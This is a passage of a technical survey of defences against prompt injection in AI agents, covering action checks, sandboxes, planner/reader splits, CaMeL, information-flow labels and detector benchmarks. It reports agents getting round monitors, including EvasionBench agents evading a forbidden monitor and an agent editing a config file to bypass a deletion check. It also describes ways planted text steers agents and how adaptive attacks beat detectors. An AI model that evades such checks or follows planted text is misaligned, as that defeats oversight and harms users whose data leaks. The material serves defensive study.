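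The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated environment, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each was safe, and a person who reviewed 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the check | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
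| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits reveal a gap in the design. When the agent could not find the command it expected for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect but which the check did not examine. The agent was using the tool at hand and was not trying to evade anything. Ji and colleagues point out that reviewing edits later is less useful when project files control live systems. Their simulation kept its records in such files, which made this route unusually easy, but teams that manage servers through configuration files work in a similar way. An order sheet inside the project folder would be exposed for the same reason.

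The 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. A follow-up in November casts more doubt on what the benchmark measures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check allowed 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that no check had access to, because the rules appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. One such rule was that only the user's own files could be removed.

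When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again, the checks allowed only 8 to 26% of the forbidden actions. They also blocked 2 to 3% of the permitted ones, down from 10 to 42%. Switching to a stronger model had not brought a similar gain. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Much of the failure in the stress test therefore came from vague requests, which are common in real work but which a user or employer can clarify.

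Yang and colleagues also measured how tool outputs affect a check's miss rate, using the same procedure for nine models. Once the rules were explicit, adding tool outputs reduced misses from 9% to 2%. For commands that cancelled a job by its number, misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the owner's name appeared only in an earlier tool output. Anthropic gives up this improvement by removing tool outputs. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how easily planted text could manipulate a check that reads them, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

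A check can also correctly match a command to the user's request and still allow damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a project's deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool also overwrote some of the project's source code. An alternative check first ran the command in an isolated copy of the system, detected the change to the file and blocked the command. The trial run added 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per command.

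### Provoking a call and fitting the request

CheckTool and MELON test whether content provokes a call, while an action check tests whether the call fits the user's request, so the same call can pass or fail depending on what the user said. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much freedom defences leave an agent, researchers got Claude Code's agent to propose a series of calls by putting instructions in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Auto mode denied some of those calls, but allowed all of them when the same instructions were in the user's message. Anthropic has made an exception for the most serious cases, and the check should now block the agent from sending code or secrets outside even if the user asks.

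If the supplier's email contains an honest request for a larger quantity, CheckTool and MELON may both raise an alarm. An action check like Anthropic's receives the employee's instruction to update the sheet, which is a good reason to allow the edit. Without the email, though, it can't verify that the new quantity is the one the supplier gave.

Both designs can catch planted text that makes the agent email a rival's quotation to a stranger. But if the employee has asked the agent to reply to the supplier and the planted text adds the quotation to that reply, the action check has to detect that the contents are wrong, even though the employee requested the message and the recipient is expected.

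## The case for limiting what the agent is able to do

A fixed rule can stop that reply without any judgement about its contents. If the company's software blocks one supplier's quotation from being sent to another supplier, the rival's figures stay inside the company even if nobody notices the planted text. Developers who use permission controls assume that some injections will succeed, so they limit what a hijacked agent can do.

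The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports that assumption, calling injection a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security, and in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) he says the same of 99%, because an attacker's job is to find the attempts that get through. In August 2026, after Anthropic reported that no attack in an outside test had succeeded against auto mode's action checks, Willison still asked for more independent confirmation and said he would work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

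### Destination lists

A destination list is the simplest of these controls. The purchasing assistant's list might contain the company's own addresses and those of its regular suppliers. If planted text makes the agent try to email the rival's quotation to a stranger, ordinary software blocks the email because the address isn't on the list. The software doesn't read the message, so disguising the contents doesn't help an attacker.

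A limit on outgoing actions still holds when the agent is completely hijacked. In the *Silent Egress* (2026) tests, the agent tried to leak data in every run, and a list of permitted domains blocked every attempt. With defences written into the prompt, leak rates were still 57 to 67%.

A list that covers all of an agent's work is broader than any one task needs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, narrow it by having a model derive rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, so planted text can't influence them. The user confirms the rules, which cover commands, files and network addresses. Software then checks every tool call against them and asks the user about anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. On three benchmarks of planted web and file content, five recent models already resisted at least 92.8% of attacks, and ClawGuard raised that to 100%. It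 was less effective against instructions hidden in skills, which are add-on files that tell an agent how to do a job. Average resistance to those attacks rose from 57% to 87%.

A list of approved destinations would not stop the reply containing the rival's quotation, because the supplier's address is on the list. Stopping it requires a rule about what data the agent can send as well as where it can send it.

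### Sandboxes with restricted network access

An agent that can run code can send data out without using its email tool. Suppose the assistant writes a script to tidy the order sheet. The script could open its own network connection, but a check on the agent's tool calls would cover only the request to run the script. A sandbox is an isolated environment whose limits apply to every program inside it, including the script.

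*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The network blocks all traffic in both directions by default. Exceptions let the agent look up addresses, reach a gateway that handles its tool requests, and contact a short list of outside hosts, typically just the one that serves the model. The sandboxes in which the agent's code runs usually have no outside access.

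Programming work needs more than that. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under restrictions, permits 205 domains that developers commonly use. All traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program that refuses every other domain. A firewall rejects any traffic not sent through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started.

The script for the order sheet doesn't need network access, so it can run in an offline sandbox that contains only the sheet. There it could still ruin the sheet, but it couldn't read the rival's quotation or send anything out.

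### Splitting the planner from the reader

Destination lists and sandboxes restrict an agent that planted text may already control. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to keep the text from taking control. One model, the planner, receives the employee's request and can call tools but never reads outside text. A second model, the reader, handles outside text but has no tools. When the planner needs a summary of the supplier's email, the reader writes one and the software stores it under a name. The planner can then use that name to have the software show the summary to the employee, without reading the summary itself.

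Planted text can make the reader give a wrong answer, but it cannot add a step that forwards a file, because the reader can't forward anything and the planner never receives the instruction.

An attacker can still manipulate the reader's answer. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the signed order to the address given in the supplier's email. The plan is correct, but the reader has to find the address, and planted text could make it return the attacker's address instead. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with pointing out this flaw in his design.

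### Labels that stay with the data

Software can catch the wrong address if it keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. It can catch the misplaced quotation if it also records who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does both. In one version of its labels, each item $x$ has a set $W(x)$ of people who could have influenced it and a set $R(x)$ of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two items, the result gets the labels

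$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

When the agent combines two items, anyone who could have influenced either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. The agent may send $x$ to a group of recipients $P$ only if all of them are allowed to read it ($P \subseteq R(x)$). It may take a consequential action only if the decision to act came from trusted sources. A developer can apply this second rule to parts of a tool call, for instance by requiring that the recipient come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message.

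Suppose only the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's email, and only the employee and the rival may read the rival's quotation. Only the employee may then read a reply that draws on both, so the software refuses to send it to the supplier, whether or not a model detects that the quotation is out of place.

Nobody can trace exactly which parts of a model's input affected its output, so FIDES treats the output as influenced by all of it. In a simple agent, one untrusted email would then taint the whole conversation and block every consequential action after it. FIDES limits the damage by storing untrusted content under a name, as in the planner/reader split. It can also restrict the reader to a short answer such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, so a company might let it influence an action even though it would not trust free text from the same email.

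With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow out directly, so someone who could observe the sequence of the agent's tool calls might still infer a little about that data from the agent's choices.

### How CaMeL combines the two

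CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, joins a planner/reader split to labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which work together as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
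3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reader, which returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by people examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

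For the supplier's email, the program might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
order   = reader("Find the item, quantity and price", email)
summary = reader("Summarise this email", email)
update_order_sheet(order)
show_to_employee(summary)
```

The planner finishes this program before any model reads the email. A planted request for the rival's quotation fails because no line in the program opens the quotation or sends anything. The planted text can still change `order` and `summary`. The label on `order` shows its contents came from the supplier, so a policy could accept a new quantity from that source but refuse a new bank account number.

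*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee as control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its actions stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. CaMeL provides this property and also enforces its policies on tool calls. Control-flow integrity does not ensure that what the reader reports is true, so the employee could still get a summary without the price change.

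### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo and found considerable drawbacks when its policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. The attack figures combine results from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 and exclude CaMeL runs that did not finish.

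| Agent | Tasks solved without attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 34 of 48 (71%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 31 of 48 (65%) | 2 of 864 |

Even with the policies off, CaMeL let through fewer than 1% of attacks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so the split was usually enough. The policies stopped the remaining attacks, but they also blocked about half of the tasks CaMeL could do without them. Because there were so few distinct tasks, the margins of error on the share of tasks solved are about 19 to 27 percentage points, and Randori's lead over CaMeL without policies on GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

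*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. CaMeL ran through an adapter, which may have put it at some disadvantage, but the result is in line with the banking test.

How much work the agent can still do depends largely on which rules the developer chooses. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo within one system. The agent solved 33.2% of tasks under FIDES-style labels, which forbid consequential actions once untrusted content is in the context, and 62.5% under rules for individual actions and their arguments. The attack success rates were 0.6% and 0.9%, so in this test the stricter policy nearly halved the number of tasks solved and added very little security.

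### Repairs and limits

Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies comes partly from letting its planner make explicit exceptions. While writing the program, before any outside text arrives, the planner may mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a particular action. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks with these exceptions and 62.5% without them.

The exceptions also explain Randori's two failures. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues think labels can't solve this problem, because the user has handed the decision to whoever wrote the file. The employee who asks the assistant to update the order sheet from an email hands over a decision in much the same way, with less at stake.

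Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling, including a case in which a program could reveal a secret by skipping a step. They gave a machine-checked proof that the labels in Randori's interpreter cover such cases. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead uses the type system of an existing programming language to reject programs that would pass classified data to an unauthorised destination. In its tests, neither of two models leaked a secret labelled as classified.

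CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, while the program is running. But some rules, such as "get a manager's approval before placing a large order", concern the order of several steps. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks all of them before the first tool call. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as an example and can repair the program.

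Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It also gave attackers more opportunities, because false information on the screen can steer the agent into a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. Zhao, Li and colleagues call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents, whose tool calls depend on what they find along the way.

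The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one agent can treat text from a database as untrusted, then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the entire request as coming from its user. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

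Models varied widely around that average. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had few of these fixed attacks left to prevent on the newest models. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

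### A comparison using a dummy secret

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared several defences against leaks presented as routine data handling. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a dummy secret, which it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. Its tools only recorded its attempted actions, so nothing left the computer. Each trial paired a clean page with one containing planted text, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when reading the clean page and leaked it when reading the other.

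GPT-4o leaked nothing in ten kinds of openly worded attack, but it leaked the secret in 40% of trials when the same leak looked like routine data handling. Removing the instruction to protect the secret made little difference, which suggests that the agent mistook the planted text for part of its task rather than being talked out of a refusal.

The researchers then tested defences on an agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

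| Defence | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a version of the model fine-tuned to resist injections | 32.5% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |
| Destination list | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The same test of GPT-4o gave 31.9% once and 40% another time, so the order of the first three rows is not reliable. SecAlign worked as intended on a standard injection, resisting all 20 attempts, while the ordinary model followed all 20. But its developers trained it for text tasks, and the protection did not carry over to an agent with tools.

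The two zeros follow largely from the design of the test, because the list blocks exactly the calls that count as leaks and the reader never holds the secret. With the split, nine of ten summaries of clean pages still named the main items, which Rahman and Kim report as 90% of usefulness kept. This result is more informative than the zero, but it comes from a small sample of an easy task, since the plan for summarising a page doesn't depend on what the page contains. They also tested only the core of CaMeL, without its labels or policies.

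A guard that searched outgoing messages for the secret did worse. With GPT-4o, a version that looked for the exact text stopped every leak of the undisguised secret, but when the agent disguised it, 60% of trials leaked with or without the guard. An improved version reversed the disguises its designers had anticipated and stopped all of those leaks, but it failed every time against one encoding it had not been tested on. A destination list doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on detecting the secret.

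All the models in these tests were small or old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open-weight models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Current models may leak much less often. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the same attacks on the ChatGPT product, all 48 attempts failed, although they could not tell which part of the product had stopped the attacks.

One result favours detection. GPT-4o-mini leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials when it acted as the agent. When the same model served as a dedicated detector, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 test pages and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It also flagged all 30 pages that used encodings the outgoing guard had not been built for, because the request was still visible on the page. Rahman and Kim treat the 100% as an upper bound because the detector's prompt listed the kinds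 of behaviour to look for. They did not test the detector against an attacker trying to hide the instruction from it.

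## Do measured detection rates hold in use?

A company that puts a detector in front of its agent can't count on a perfect score like GPT-4o-mini's. The agent will read different kinds of text from the test, almost all of it harmless, and an attacker who fails once can try again.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark of prompts, emails or documents, but inside an agent, a detector mostly screens software-generated records, lists and confirmation messages. In October 2026, Liu tested whether benchmark scores predict how a detector performs on this material. The test covered fifteen small, downloadable detectors (68 million to 1.5 billion parameters), including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. It did not cover commercial detectors available only as online services.

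To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the tool calls that AgentDojo lists as the solution to each user task, with no language model and no planted text. This produced 339 outputs. To get injected outputs, Liu put one of AgentDojo's standard attacks in every place where outside text could appear and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo rewraps long passages when it writes out a record, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless.

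The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu collected another 1,533 harmless outputs from its tasks. The benchmark contains no attack instructions, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller would write on a real marketplace. For comparison, Liu ran the detectors on BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions inserted into emails, tables and programming answers.

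Each detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Liu therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted how many injections it caught. A detector that screens every tool output needs a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower, since even 1% interrupts about 3% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

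The adjustment can greatly change the measured detection rate. At its usual threshold, the PIGuard detector caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same set. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

The table gives results for seven of the detectors. It lists false-alarm rates at each detector's usual threshold, and detection rates at the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

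| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
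| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai had concluded in 2025, after comparing detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables, that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. A company that deployed it on that basis could have faced many false alarms. At its usual threshold, PIGuard would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attacker involved. It gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

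Liu compared the detectors' rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When detectors were ranked by detection rate, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which could easily be chance with only fifteen detectors. Rankings by false alarms were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

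False alarms are also the easier of the two errors for a company to measure, because it can replay its own agent's routine tool calls and count how many the detector flags. Testing on ordinary prose instead can greatly understate the false alarm rate. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

### Why the training data matters so much

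Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training examples. Only two of the fifteen detectors had enough published training data to check this, but both fit the explanation.

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 whole emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA, with and without attacks. The training data included none of the attacks in Liu's main test, so PIGuard had not simply memorised the answers. But the test attacks came from the same benchmark and appeared in the same kinds of text, so the 95.1% measures how well PIGuard handles inputs similar to its training data.

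Training on an attack's wording evidently did little to help PIGuard detect it inside a product record. Liu planted 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench product names, and 53 of them also appeared in PIGuard's training data, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. With only nine attacks in the second group, the comparison could have missed a small benefit from training.

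Horizon-Labs' developers, by contrast, trained it on collections of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched these collections and found no attack from any of the benchmarks, yet Horizon-Labs caught the most injections on both agent benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so the training data may still have included paraphrases of the benchmark attacks.

The explanation also fits Prismor's fall from 72.2% to 15.2%. Its developers trained it on direct prompt injections, which address the model openly. AgentDojo's attacks are similar, but the instructions in the τ-bench product names look different.

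Changing the format of tool outputs can reduce false alarms without fixing the underlying mismatch. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-alarm rate at its usual threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it detected almost as many injections as before. But with the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, it still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

Giving the detector the user's request had mixed results. Liu gave two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the request along with each tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the agent benchmarks, more than most of the specialised detectors but fewer than the best. With the request added, Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so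 the request may have been an unfamiliar kind of input. In the Gemini experiments, extra context had helped a much larger model that could probably use it without special training.

Detectors that examine an agent's actions may have a similar problem with tools that were not in their training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. In every evaluation, at least one tool in the test also appeared in the training data. A high score could therefore depend partly on training with the same tools, and a company with its own ordering system would have to test the detector again on that system.

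A single score hides much of this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) recommends testing each detector on four kinds of input: familiar text, harmless text built like an attack, disguised attacks, and text from new fields or in new formats. Its harmless texts are deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rates on them show where a detector is too sensitive but do not predict the rate in everyday use.

Liu's figures will not hold exactly in use either. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and real web pages and documents are messier. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs later used to measure the false-alarm rate, whereas a company has to choose one in advance. In the main AgentDojo set, 1% of the harmless outputs is only about six items, so a few unusual ones can change the threshold a lot. For one general-purpose model, the 95% interval for the detection rate therefore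 ran from 27% to 75%.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector performs as well in use as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, catching 82% of injections with 1% false alarms. Suppose also that one tool output in 10,000 carries an injection, which is ten times rarer than in the earlier mailbox example. A company whose agents read a million outputs would then have:

- 100 injected outputs, of which the detector catches 82 and misses 18;
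- 999,900 harmless outputs, of which it flags 9,999.

Only 82 of the 10,081 alarms are genuine, or about one in 123. In general, if a share $p$ of outputs carries an injection, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the genuine share of its alarms is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

As attacks become rarer, a smaller share of a detector's alarms are genuine, even though its detection rate and false-alarm rate do not change. The ROC curve, a common way to present a detector's performance, plots only those two rates, so it does not show this decline. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tested one published monitor prompt on an open model and found that most of its alarms would be false even if 2% of sessions contained an attack.

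For half the alarms to be genuine in the million-output example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 harmless outputs. Establishing that rate would take a test of roughly 36,500 harmless outputs without a single false alarm. Liu's two replays together contain 1,872. Zero false alarms on sets of that size is encouraging, but a detector that would raise 1,000 false alarms per million outputs could produce that result as well as one that would raise 80.

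False alarms are the greatest burden when people have to review them. At a minute per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 168 hours looking for the 82 attacks and would probably miss many of them.

Anthropic has evidence on how people handle a long series of mostly harmless requests. In its study, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and one permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's action check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real employee, and approving a command differs from reviewing a detector's alarm. Even so, it seems unwise to assume a reviewer will catch one real attack among 122 false alarms.

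Published figures from real use rarely separate true alarms from false ones. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. Some of the blocks may well have been useful. But if errors are independent, the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March would give a session with 26 harmless calls about a 10% chance of at least one block.

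A second set of figures comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference favours auto mode, but users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different kinds of work. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so it can't provide a miss rate.

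### When an attacker can try again

Anyone who knows the purchasing assistant's email address can write to it more than once. If a detector misses a share $m$ of injections, and $n$ attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the detector is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With the 18% miss rate that Horizon-Labs had on AgentDojo, it is about 98%. The agent may still ignore planted text that the detector misses.

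The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which may not hold. Twenty copies of the same email would probably all pass or all fail, so the formula overstates the risk from an attacker who just resends one email. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

A company can limit repeated attempts by blocking a sender after the first alarm. The attacker then gets past the detector only if the first email does, which happens one time in 20 at a 5% miss rate. Blocking works less well if the attacker can switch to a new address. It also requires most alarms to be correct, because in the million-output example the company would be reacting to 9,999 harmless items, some of them from honest suppliers.

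Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds, since an adaptive attacker would lower them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to twelve published defences and succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers used ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

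The agent itself can also try repeatedly to get past a check. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something a monitor forbids. Nobody told the agents to evade the monitor, but with three tries per task, they did so on up to 88% of tasks, depending on the model. An action check that blocks a call and lets the agent try another way therefore needs a limit on retries, like the one in auto mode.

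### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest published result on the other side comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The planted text was meant to cause irreversible harm, such as a data leak, financial fraud or the theft of login details, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

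That zero is an attack success rate for the whole system, so it doesn't mean that auto mode's safeguards caught every attack. The average success rate of 0.09% without them corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three models faced all 720. That is too few to measure how much auto mode added. The action check had missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, which is consistent with the zero because Apollo tested the check alone, with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

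In the same test, the effect of safeguards is easier to see when the model is less resistant. Attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. These figures may already have been out of date when Anthropic published them, because OpenAI had released a new version of its review shortly before.

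Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the models in the comparison. The attacks worked on a rival's model but almost never on newer Claude models, which is a little surprising. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist the old one's weaknesses. If so, the test would understate what an attacker could do by developing new attacks against a current Claude model.

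A statistical bound helps to show how much the zero can establish. Imagine drawing further scenarios in the same way as the original 72, and let $q$ be the share in which the attack works. The chance of drawing 72 scenarios with no working attack is $(1-q)^{72}$. If results this lucky occur only 5% of the time,

$$(1-q)^{72}=0.05,\qquad q\approx 4.1\%$$

So the test makes it unlikely that attacks would work in more than about 4% of similar scenarios. Using all 720 attempts instead of the 72 scenarios would lower the bound to 0.4%, but that would treat ten runs of the same planted text as ten different attacks. If a text fails once because the model recognises the trick, it will probably fail the other nine times for the same reason. The extra runs do help find attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once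 in ten runs, but one that succeeds in one run out of 100 has only a 10% chance.

The true rate may be far below 4%, but if it were 4%, an attacker who tried 20 different scenarios would have a 56% chance of finding at least one that worked. The bound also applies only to scenarios like those Trajectory Labs tested, not to other kinds of attack.

### About 6,000 emails to one agent

HackMyClaw was a public challenge with many more participants and no fixed set of attacks. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that had access to a file containing a secret. Anyone could email the agent to try to extract the secret. The defence was a 15-line prompt that told the agent never to reveal the file or act on instructions in emails. Within three days, the agent had received 4,000 emails from 1,600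 senders, including fake support tickets and messages from supposed administrators. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) notes that by June there had been 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret.

The 6,000 failed attempts are good evidence that casual attacks rarely work on a strong model, even one without an elaborate defence. Willison thinks that AI companies' training against injection has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

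The conditions were also unusually favourable to the agent. Nearly every email was an attack, so it lost nothing by being suspicious. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its notes that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked like more attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When somebody congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. A purchasing assistant that treated friendly suppliers this way would soon be replaced. The challenge included no honest correspondence, so nobody could measure the agent's false alarms.

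Its private data was also easy to identify. The prompt named the file and marked its contents as off limits, whereas a rival's quotation might sit in an inbox among thousands of messages, not marked as confidential. Most participants made single attempts and had little chance to learn from the agent's answers. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, and would have the agent answer every email in a future test.

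### A demonstration outside the test set

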